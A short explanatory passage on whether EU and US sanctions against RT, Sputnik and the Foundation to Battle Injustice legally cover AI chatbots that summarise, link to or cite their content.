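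The EU's ban on RT and Sputnik forbids operators to broadcast their content or help to broadcast it, including over the internet. It doesn't mention AI assistants, so lawyers could dispute whether summarising or linking to an RT article breaks it. The EU and US have also sanctioned the Foundation to Battle Injustice, but such sanctions typically freeze an organisation's assets and bar others from funding it, which would not obviously prohibit a chatbot from citing its reports. Even if the law clearly required assistants to block sanctioned outlets, they could miss copies on other sites.
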